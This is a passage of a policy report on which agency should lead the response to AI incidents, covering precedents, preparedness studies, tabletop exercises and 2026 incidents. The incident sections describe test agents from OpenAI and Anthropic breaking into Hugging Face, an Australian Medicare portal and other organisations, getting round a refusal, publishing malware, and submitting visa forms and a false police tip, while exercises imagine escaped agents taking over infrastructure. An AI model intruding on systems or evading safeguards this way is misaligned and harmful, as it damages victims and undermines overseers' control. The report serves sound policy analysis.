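War Department lawyers had already drafted a bill to create an atomic energy commission. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. The May-Johnson bill proposed a part-time commission of nine with a powerful administrator, allowed serving military officers to hold these posts, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. May's committee held one day of hearings and added a second only under pressure.

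Scientists from the project fought the bill because they feared that the army would stay in control under another name and that secrecy would stifle research. Many of them travelled to Washington to lobby politicians, who had just learned what a nuclear weapon was and were eager to hear from them. President Truman's support for the bill faded. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that proposed a full-time commission of five civilians.

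Congress amended McMahon's bill before passing it. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets made the case for military control look stronger. The compromise added a Military Liaison Committee, whose objections to the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions could be taken to the president. NIST agreed to a similar appeal route in 1989. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the commission took over on 1 January 1947, sixteen months after Japan's surrender.

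The handover worked partly because the government could transfer everything at once. The commission received the plants, the materials, the records, nearly 4,000 civilian government workers and contracts employing about 38,000 people. Companies and universities had been running the main sites for the army, and they kept running them for the commission. The sixteen-month wait still did damage. Many leading scientists left while Congress argued, and the commissioners discovered in early 1947 that the country had very few usable bombs.

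Civilian control also allowed extreme secrecy. The Act treated information about atomic weapons as secret from its creation, unless the commission decided otherwise. The commission had custody of the bombs at first, but Truman began transferring them back to the armed forces in 1951, during the Korean War, and the military eventually held nearly the whole stockpile. Research and production stayed under civilian control.

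### Germany moves the codemakers

The Computer Security Act failed because the experts worked for the intelligence service. Germany dealt with the same problem. For decades the West German government's encryption experts worked in the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service. The same office protected German communications and tried to read other countries'. In the late 1980s the government renamed the office and gave it a wider role in computer security. A law of December 1990 created a separate body, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which opened on 1 January 1991 under the interior ministry.

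The BND kept the codebreaking work, but many of the codemakers moved to the new civil agency, the BSI. Its first president, Otto Leiberich, was a mathematician who had run the cipher office. The BSI therefore started with people who could judge an encryption method on their own, and NIST badly needed such people in 2006. Britain later did the opposite and set up the NCSC inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency.

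Nobody had intended the BND's role to be temporary, and nobody had to take it from an unwilling agency, so the German case is more a contrast to the American one than another example of an interim role. The split also left in place a conflict of interest over software flaws, much like the NSA's. The interior ministry controls the federal police and the domestic intelligence service as well as the BSI, and the law directs the BSI to support them. In 2021, thirty years after the split, an incoming German government was still promising to make the BSI more independent.

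### How long emergencies last

These stories concern particular agencies. The broader American record on temporary powers includes many more cases, though each of them tells us less.

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that they gave presidents some 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it sooner.

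Presidents have routinely renewed emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. Jimmy Carter declared one over the hostage crisis in Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. By early 2024 presidents had declared roughly eighty emergencies under the Act, and about half were still in force. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019 over his emergency at the Mexican border. The clearest success in ending one was the Covid-19 emergency, which began in March 2020 and which Congress and President Biden ended by law in April 2023.

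These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Most of the long-lived emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments or groups, and they last because the underlying disputes remain unresolved. But the figures do show that an annual deadline achieves little when the person who benefits from the power also renews it.

### Surveillance powers with expiry dates

Surveillance laws are a fairer test of sunset clauses, because they expire unless Congress renews them. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain a secret court order for almost any business records. The NSA used it for years to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which followed the short-lived Protect America Act, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies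 without a court order for each target.

| Power | Enacted | Extensions | Lapses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | October 2001 | 9 | About a day in June 2015; again in March 2020 | Never renewed after 2020 |
| Protect America Act | August 2007 | 1, of about two weeks | February 2008 | Section 702 replaced it five months later |
| Section 702 | July 2008 | 7 | Briefly in April 2024; again in June 2026 | Not renewed by mid-July 2026 |

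Nine of the sixteen extensions of sections 215 and 702 lasted four months or less. Congress often used them to delay a decision rather than to review the powers. In April this year, it extended section 702 for less than two weeks after a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal had both failed, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The House then approved a six-week extension by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). That was 70% of the votes cast, enough to meet even Ackerman's rising thresholds for the first several months of an emergency.

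In June the House rejected another three-week extension of Section 702 by 218 to 198, with 19 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. The latest dated evidence that Congress had not revived it is an 18 July summary on the civic website Modern Action, *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed* (2026).

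The surveillance continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, orders issued before the repeal stay in force until they expire. A court had approved another year in March, so collection could continue until March 2027, as EPIC noted. In 2008, a court likewise held that the government could still enforce directives issued under the Protect America Act before it expired. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public that the lapse was "clearly" not a horrific risk, though he thought it irresponsible of Congress to accept any avoidable risk. Companies might stop cooperating, according to Newsday, but the Research Service points out that the court can still compel them.

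Before the surveillance power lapsed, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president can authorise surveillance this way, a legislature may not be able to end a power by refusing to renew it.

Expiry dates gave Congress leverage to change these powers. The 2015 renewal of section 215 ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and the 2024 renewal of section 702 made 56 changes to it. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* found that supporters and critics disagreed on what the figures showed about those changes. But the 2015 reform followed two years of public anger over the Snowden leaks. By then Congress had extended the power seven times, while most of the public did not know what there was to object to.

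### A military job that ended on time

The military's part in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines, was close to a model interim role. The health and defence departments launched the programme together in May 2020. An army general, Gustave Perna, ran its operations, and the military supplied planners, logistics experts and contracting staff that the health department lacked.

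The two departments agreed to end the partnership by 31 December 2021, and it ended on that date, after about nineteen months. The health department set up its own office to take over the work. Army contracting officers continued to buy vaccines in 2022, but as a service to the health department, which was now in charge.

This handover was easier than one from the NSA would be for AI incidents, for several reasons. The successor was an existing large department that had been a partner from the first day. By late 2021, delivering vaccines was routine work for states and pharmacies. Above all, the army had no reason to want the job for long. It gained no intelligence from shipping vaccines, and the project took planners away from military posts. The NSA would find AI companies' incident reports much more useful.

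### What the cases leave open

These cases can't give a reliable estimate of p, the chance in the earlier formula that an interim role outlasts its need. They were chosen because they are well known, and roles tend to become well known when people fight over them. An agency that helped a civil department for six months and then withdrew would leave little trace. Secret roles that were quietly extended would leave even less, so these cases could overstate or understate p.

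The cases are more informative about what ends a role. The pressure came from outside the government both times, from scientists in 1946 and from database companies, banks and civil liberties groups in 1987. They could object because they could read the bill or directive. Beckstrom's complaint in 2009 concerned a directive that the public could not see, and it led to a memorandum between departments instead of a law.

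AI also differs from the earlier cases in who holds the information. In 1946 the army owned nearly everything the commission needed, and in 1988 the computers covered by the new Act belonged to the government. With AI incidents, most of the evidence and much of the expertise belong to a few private companies. A president could order the NSA to give CISA its files and lend it staff, but couldn't transfer the companies' ties with the NSA in the same way. But private ownership could also make the handover easier, since the companies would keep their logs and their knowledge of the models whichever agency was in charge. The earlier cases are no guide to this, because in each of them the government already had what it was handing over.

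## What preparedness studies and exercises found

Because the earlier handovers are a poor guide to AI incidents, some researchers and officials have studied what a government would need to respond to one, and others have run exercises in which officials work through an invented crisis. There is little work of either kind. Gruetzemacher noted in May 2026 that research on preventing a loss of control is extensive, but very little covers what to do afterwards.

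These studies mix findings with recommendations. One finding, which can be checked, is that federal hiring takes three to six months. The proposal that CISA lead the response is a recommendation, and although it may be sensible, its inclusion in a report isn't evidence for it.

### Who should get the first report

The most specific proposal, and one of the oldest, is *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force. It asked Congress to set up a clearinghouse in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department and is a civil regulator despite its name. The clearinghouse would start with $8 million a year to receive, sort and pass on 100 to 1,000 reports annually, and other agencies would take the lead on particular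 risks. In FAS's example, a company finds that its model can break into simulated computer systems unaided. The bureau passes the report to CISA, which checks the claim and arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find flaws in their own systems. The most severe threats would go up to the president and the National Security Council.

FAS wanted its clearinghouse to collect reports of dangerous AI abilities, which it hoped would prevent incidents, so the clearinghouse would not have taken the engineer's call about the hospital. The proposal is still useful because it compares several possible hosts, including CISA, an Energy Department office and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. One advantage of the institute was that companies might worry less about reporting to a body that didn't regulate them. This advantage has looked more important since June 2026, when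 the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

FAS also came closer than the other studies to proposing an interim role. If no agency was clearly responsible for a threat, the AI Safety Institute, a civil testing body, would be "interim lead" until the government found a better one. FAS set no date or readiness test for the handover.

Ortega left his agency unnamed but described its work in more detail. In his invented example, a developer discovers that somebody has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. The developer had claimed before release that its safeguards would prevent such misuse, so the event counts as an incident. The response then runs as follows:

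1. Six hours after the discovery, the developer calls the agency's emergency line. It describes the attack, what it has blocked and what it knows about the attacker.
2. The agency warns the grid's operators, checks that the attack hasn't happened yet and passes the attacker's details to the police.
3. Twenty days after the report, with the incident contained, the agency obtains the attacker's exchanges with the model and works out how he got past the safeguards.
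4. The agency orders developers to test for the same weakness before they release new systems.

The precedents support Ortega's 24-hour deadline well. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report an organism's escape. The precedents are less helpful on who should do what after the report. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can make rules. Ortega would let one agency coordinate the response, investigate and give binding orders. If that agency were the NSA, its emergency role would become a regulatory one by the third week.

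He also set aside the question of whether any agency has the technical capacity to do the investigation, although the case for an interim role depends on it. *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the paper, describes the agency bringing together experts on AI, bioweapons and pandemics from across government, but doesn't name the agency either.

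The other 2025 reports don't settle who should be told first about an AI incident. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting, but their summary doesn't name a recipient. CNAS wanted CAISI to lead the federal government's work on AI risks and wanted AI companies to help update CISA's response playbooks, but its list of recommendations doesn't assign first reports to any one body. CAISI and CISA are both civilian bodies. In the full report, CNAS estimated that CAISI needs $59.2 million a year, roughly four times its current funding. It also proposed a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council, modelled on the group that coordinates cyber policy under PPD-41. The cyber group meets between crises as well as during them, which CNAS thought essential.

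*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended a permanent operations centre and a lead body with more authority, "such as CISA". CSIS argued that the government had coordinated badly even in smaller attacks.

The Trump administration's plan also relies on a civilian agency, at least for writing the standards. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry on bringing AI into incident response. Raunak and Cihon's May 2026 presentation, *AI Incident Management*, is subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", which suggests an early stage. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a Chinese national standards committee had already drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services by December 2024, and issued it in September 2025.

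Every author here who named a body to receive reports or lead the work named a civil one, and nobody proposed giving the first report to an intelligence or defence agency. The preference for a civil body is a widely shared opinion among people who work on AI policy rather than a research result, because none of them tried the alternatives.

### Findings about hiring and detection

The firmest findings concern staffing. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, draws on interviews with practitioners inside and outside government and on an analysis of federal hiring law. It also describes seven possible crises, two of them in depth. The seven include an agent spreading across networks, a hidden backdoor in an AI system that runs infrastructure, and a defence system whose mistake sets off a military escalation. These scenarios only illustrate the need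 for outside experts, and the evidence on hiring comes from the interviews and the legal analysis.

Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and each of the three most promising has a catch:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies share the cost of staff with an outside employer, but excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers.
- Agencies can appoint private experts and consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do.
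- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but offer no way to share the cost with the expert's employer.

A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take six months to more than a year. Many AI experts in America aren't citizens and can't get a clearance.

The NSA's staff already have clearances, but the agency would face the same delays as soon as it needed outside AI experts. It would probably need a high clearance for more of them than CISA would. CISA could show a hospital's unclassified logs to an expert with no clearance, if it had a quick way to hire one.

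The main recommendation is a national AI reserve corps, a pool of cleared outside experts who would train together and serve for short periods. The Institute for Law & AI report suggests placing it in the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST, none of which is an intelligence or defence agency. The reason for a reserve is that employing hundreds of permanent specialists at market salaries would cost too much. This affects how an interim role could end, because CISA might never pass a readiness test that required it to employ all its AI experts permanently, but could pass one that counted reservists.

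Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They also found that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. These findings are good reasons for early reporting, but they don't favor the NSA over CISA, because either agency would depend on the same developers for the first warning.

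### Officials in invented crises

In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles in a fictional crisis and say what they would do. On 13 June 2024, the US government held its first such exercise with industry on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reported that CISA's partnership with industry ran the exercise and that the scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. That scenario differs considerably from an agent escaping from its developer, but the exercise did cover ordinary first-response work, such as who tells whom.

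A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. Microsoft and Scale AI hosted the two exercises, and CISA credited the exercises with refining the playbook. CISA's press release on the first exercise included praise from participating companies, but that praise is weak evidence.

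RAND's exercises start much later in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, beginning in spring 2025. A cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

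The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. If China had attacked, they favoured a forceful response and steps to prevent a move in the Taiwan Strait, but if an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They couldn't do both, so they wanted a faster way to identify the attacker.

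This supports the earlier argument for involving agencies that hold secret intelligence. But the players also identified steps that made sense whoever was behind the incident, including hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A civil agency could start on some of these while an intelligence agency looked for the culprit.

The players had trouble with the practical steps. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems but didn't know which those were, or how the government would get the owners to cooperate. They fell back on Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors to identify infrastructure to protect. In one run, players pointed out that the agent had probably compromised the communications they planned to use.

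The attendance figures that Smith and colleagues reported add up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The organisers invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, but their list does not include Homeland Security, which CISA is part of. Its absence may have shifted the discussion towards adversaries and deterrence and away from helping victims.

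*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download.

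The officials spent time debating whether they had a national crisis. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer was also awkward, because it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They found that giving specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than issuing broad alerts or staying silent. Civil cyber agencies routinely give this kind of advice.

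The debate over whether this was a crisis is consistent with Somani and colleagues' earlier finding that there is no clear threshold for an emergency response. But Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both projects, so the two findings are not fully independent.

| Exercise | Players | Scenario | Who was in charge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | More than 50 experts in the first of two | Cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system | CISA's partnership with industry ran the exercise | A playbook for sharing information |
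| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | 50 in four runs | AI agents attack infrastructure | A simulated National Security Council committee | No quick way to identify the attacker or shut down selected systems |
| Shamir and colleagues, 2026 | 15 to 20 in each of three countries | Criminals misuse a state-backed model | A simulated cabinet | No agreed threshold for a crisis; dependence on the developer |

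RAND has run many more of these exercises, hundreds in total according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) reported on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Predd, Chessen and Smith (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) described another exercise in the series, in which the facilitator again played the National Security Advisor. Girven, who works on the series, says its aim is preparedness rather than prediction. Even hundreds of runs therefore wouldn't show how often real officials would choose a particular response.

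Some other exercises have less to do with first response. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, spent a day with a research institute in spring 2025 exploring possible futures for AI and security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* called the findings preliminary. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, runs one-hour role-plays for organisations that use AI. In one from its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a data scientist finds bias in a tool for spotting fake videos just as a video with serious geopolitical consequences needs checking. The incident could start a conflict, but it involves no intruder for a security agency to pursue.

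### Nobody has compared a security lead with a civil one

All this work assumes that a particular body should be in charge, but the body varies. The policy papers mostly give the role to civil bodies. RAND's American exercises put the players on a security council, and its European ones put them in a cabinet. The European officials talked more about the developer and less about hostile states than the American players did, but they also faced a different crisis in a different country, so the choice of cabinet over security council may have had nothing to do with it.

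A simulated security council also differs from a response led by the NSA. The Principals Committee consists mainly of civilian officials and works above the level of the staff who read logs or call hospitals. In RAND's scenario, 26 people have already died when the exercise begins, so it had little to do with the first few hours, when the choice between CISA and the NSA would matter most.

FAS and the surge-capacity researchers did compare possible host agencies, but only on paper, and neither shortlist included the NSA or the FBI.

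A fair test would be relatively easy to design. The organisers would give every group the hospital scenario, with CISA in charge and the NSA helping in a randomly chosen half of the groups, and the reverse in the rest. They could then time how long each group took to send other hospitals a usable warning. Smith and colleagues already planned to repeat their scenario with new capabilities available to the players, so also varying the lead agency would be a small change.

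Comparing CISA with NSA in an exercise would take more than a handful of runs. With four groups, two playing each agency, both CISA groups would beat both NSA groups by luck one time in six. With ten groups, five playing each agency, all the CISA groups would beat all the NSA groups by luck only one time in 252. Even then, the exercise would measure how well the players performed with the powers and information the organisers gave them, not whether the real CISA would have staff available on a weekend.

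### Why exercises can't measure mandate creep

Exercises are good at exposing gaps in communication because the gaps show up as soon as a player asks for something, such as a list of vulnerable systems, and nobody has it. An exercise can reveal these gaps in two hours, without any real harm occurring.

The Robot Insurgency story covers about a week, but mandate creep takes much longer and happens through decisions that these exercises leave out. No player has to write next year's budget, hire staff whose jobs depend on the new role, or decide what to do with the hospital's records after the emergency. All players give up their powers when the session ends. If players handed authority to the NSA in all four runs, that would show only that they found it useful in a crisis.

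Organisers could add a turn set a year later, in which the NSA asks to keep the role and CISA says it is nearly ready. This might show which arguments persuade officials, and whether anyone thinks to ask for the agency's records. But a real official who ends the NSA's role might lose budget, make enemies at work and be blamed if the next incident goes badly, and a player faces none of these risks.

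Exercises could also contribute slightly to mandate creep. CISA's 2024 exercises gave AI companies some practice working with a civil agency. If the NSA ran the next few years of exercises as part of an interim role, the companies would get that practice with the NSA instead.

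## Who responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Between April and August 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers or sent forms to live government websites. For four cases, there is enough public evidence to reconstruct the response. Unlike in the hospital case, the agents in these four had finished before a government heard about them, as far as anyone has disclosed.

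### Hugging Face looks after itself

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early that week without knowing whose agents they were. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It had used an AI model running on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. Few victims could do that analysis themselves, and a hospital, for example, would have needed somebody else to do it.

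OpenAI took longer to notice. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led its staff to suspicious activity in their own research network, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. According to OpenAI's technical report, this is how the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

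OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. By then it had stopped the tests, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model responsible. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) named its outside investigators as the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Private organisations therefore did all the publicly known containment and investigation.

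The FBI heard about the intrusion at Hugging Face before OpenAI knew it was responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The bureau declined to comment, and public accounts do not show whether it did more than take the report. Its position became awkward on 21 July, when the intruder turned out to belong to an American company that had not meant to attack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In October, lawmakers and lawyers were still debating whether AI companies could be held liable for such hacks under computer crime or consumer law, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

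The company reports and press coverage mention no action by CISA or the NSA. That is only weak evidence that they did nothing, since CISA could have given advice by phone and the NSA rarely announces its work. But helping victims is CISA's job under PPD-41, and the help that Hugging Face acknowledged came from private specialists.

No American official took charge in public either, so most of the questions came from Congress. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Two Democratic members of the House had already written to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. No American law required the company to answer (Fortune, 2026).

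There was at least one similar case. On 7 September the European Commission, a civil regulator, confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked. Members of Congress had not obtained one. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so we can't tell whether it came early enough to be useful.

### A tip-off at 2.42 in the morning

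The Australian case is the best documented because the evidence includes the government's own emails and text messages. Senator Fatima Payman requested them, and ministers released almost 100 pages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day timeline based on them.

On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI has found no evidence that it saw patients' records. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a mailbox for security tips from the public.

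Staff at Services Australia did not see OpenAI's email until the following afternoon, a Friday, and they began testing the claim on Monday. The agency has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI had written to a mailbox that staff checked only once a day.

On Tuesday 15 September the agency's testers confirmed the flaw and its executives agreed to take the portal offline. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency, learned of the incident after that decision, at 5.26pm, and the portal went down at 6pm. The sequence therefore doesn't show that ASD prompted the shutdown.

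ASD then worked with Services Australia to understand what had happened. On 16 September it asked OpenAI's Australian staff for more information, and the next day it helped arrange a call, for five days later, with the company's security team in San Francisco. By 19 September, Services Australia was already holding its own discussions with OpenAI. ASD did not need its power to take over a company's computers, because the portal belonged to a government agency that was willing to switch it off.

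Australia's AI Safety Institute, a civil body in the industry department, heard about the incident on 19 September, four days after ASD did. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator also heard that day. When a ministerial adviser asked whether the institute was involved, Services Australia's chief information security officer replied that the initial effort had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt". That order was sensible for an intrusion, but for nine days it left out the specialists who might have explained why the agent had got round a refusal and whether it was likely to do so again elsewhere.

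The same official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the government's agreement, and ministers' staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. In this case a civil agency wanted to control the news, a kind of secrecy that critics worry about in security agencies.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email. He said that ASD was helping with a forensic investigation and that a taskforce would review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His department led the taskforce, and ASD and the AI Safety Institute took part, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. The taskforce would also consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to refer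 the case to the police.

Australia kept civil bodies in the lead, and its signals intelligence agency assisted them. The case shows that this arrangement can work when little is at stake. Services Australia rated the impact as low from the start, so nobody had a strong reason to challenge its lead.

### What the Australian inquiry changed

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quoted him as saying the company had since learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information". When asked, he agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not written. This admission is some of the more credible evidence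 in the case because a company has little to gain from making it.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, send regular updates and check its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Of these promises, immediate notification would have made the biggest difference in September, but it is voluntary.

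By December 2026 the inquiry had led OpenAI to change its commitments, but Australian law had apparently not changed. Ministers were considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, as well as dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. The committee does not seem to have published its findings. The most practical change was a request the minister for government services made before the hearing, independently of the inquiry, to move the portal's data from its ageing system to a better-protected government site.

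### Anthropic searches its records

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing the records of its own cyber security tests. It began the review and stopped the tests two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. By 24 July it had identified three organisations that its models had breached, the earliest in April. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. It doesn't name any government body that Anthropic informed, and it doesn't mention the FBI, CISA or the NSA. The government doesn't seem to have commented on the breaches when they became public.

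Anthropic worked with the victims on repairs and later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The fastest containment was automatic. In one test, a model published a malicious program on a public software registry, and the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. CISA or the NSA probably would not have removed it faster.

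Anthropic later widened its search to less serious cases and found that a test model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic told officials on 8 October. The department had processed none of the applications and said that nobody had hacked its systems, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). PJ Media dated 19 of the applications to August 2025, but HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dated them to August 2026 and the other one to May. MeriTalk also dated all 20 to 2026.

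Anthropic said the activity had stopped, so there was little left for anyone to contain. It also cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

This time a security official spoke for the government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force was also planning a reporting system and had warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late notice. PJ Media noted that the force had not specified any penalty. Clayton's instructions did not require secret intelligence, and a civil official could have given them just as well.

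On 28 September, Anthropic's search also uncovered a false tip about an unsolved murder. One of its models had invented the tip and submitted it to a website during a test on 18 July. A spam filter stopped it before homicide investigators saw it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about it on 7 October. The incident was trivial, but it is useful for comparison because every date is public.

### Where the time went

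| Case | When it happened | When the AI company found out | First notice to an authority | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by the 12th | 10 September, from OpenAI | 24 September |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July | None named | 30 July |
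| Visa applications | May and August | Not published | 8 October, from Anthropic | By 10 October |
| False tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, from Anthropic | By 10 October |

Australians learned of the Medicare breach 98 days after it happened. OpenAI notified their government after 84 days, 14 days before the public found out. OpenAI did not know about the breach for more than half of those 84 days, so the period was not entirely a delay in reporting, though people often describe it that way.

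The next table shows how many days the AI company took to discover each incident, and how many it then took to tell the victim or an authority. Ranges mark cases where only the month is public.

| Case | Days to discovery | Discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | 44–55 | 29–40 | 84 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 |
| Visa applications, August | Unknown | Unknown | 38–68 |
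| Visa application, May | Unknown | Unknown | 130–160 |
| False tip to police | 72 | 9 | 81 |

In every incident where both times are known, discovering the incident took longer than giving notice of it afterwards. A law requiring companies to report within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by at least four weeks, but it would have made almost no difference to when notice was given of Anthropic's breaches. Companies could save more time by monitoring their agents as they run. Fortune (2026) similarly argued, based on OpenAI's report, that near-real-time monitoring is critical to preventing another such breach.

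OpenAI also missed warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to agents in a cyber security test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to the system the agents were using. They took the system offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the breach. OpenAI's leaders had not understood the significance of what the agents were doing, so even a strict duty to report might not have produced a useful report that week.

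### Relying on the companies' word

Most of these dates come from the companies whose models caused the incidents. Hugging Face and the Australian emails provide some independent confirmation, but nobody outside Anthropic appears to have noticed its three breaches before it disclosed them.

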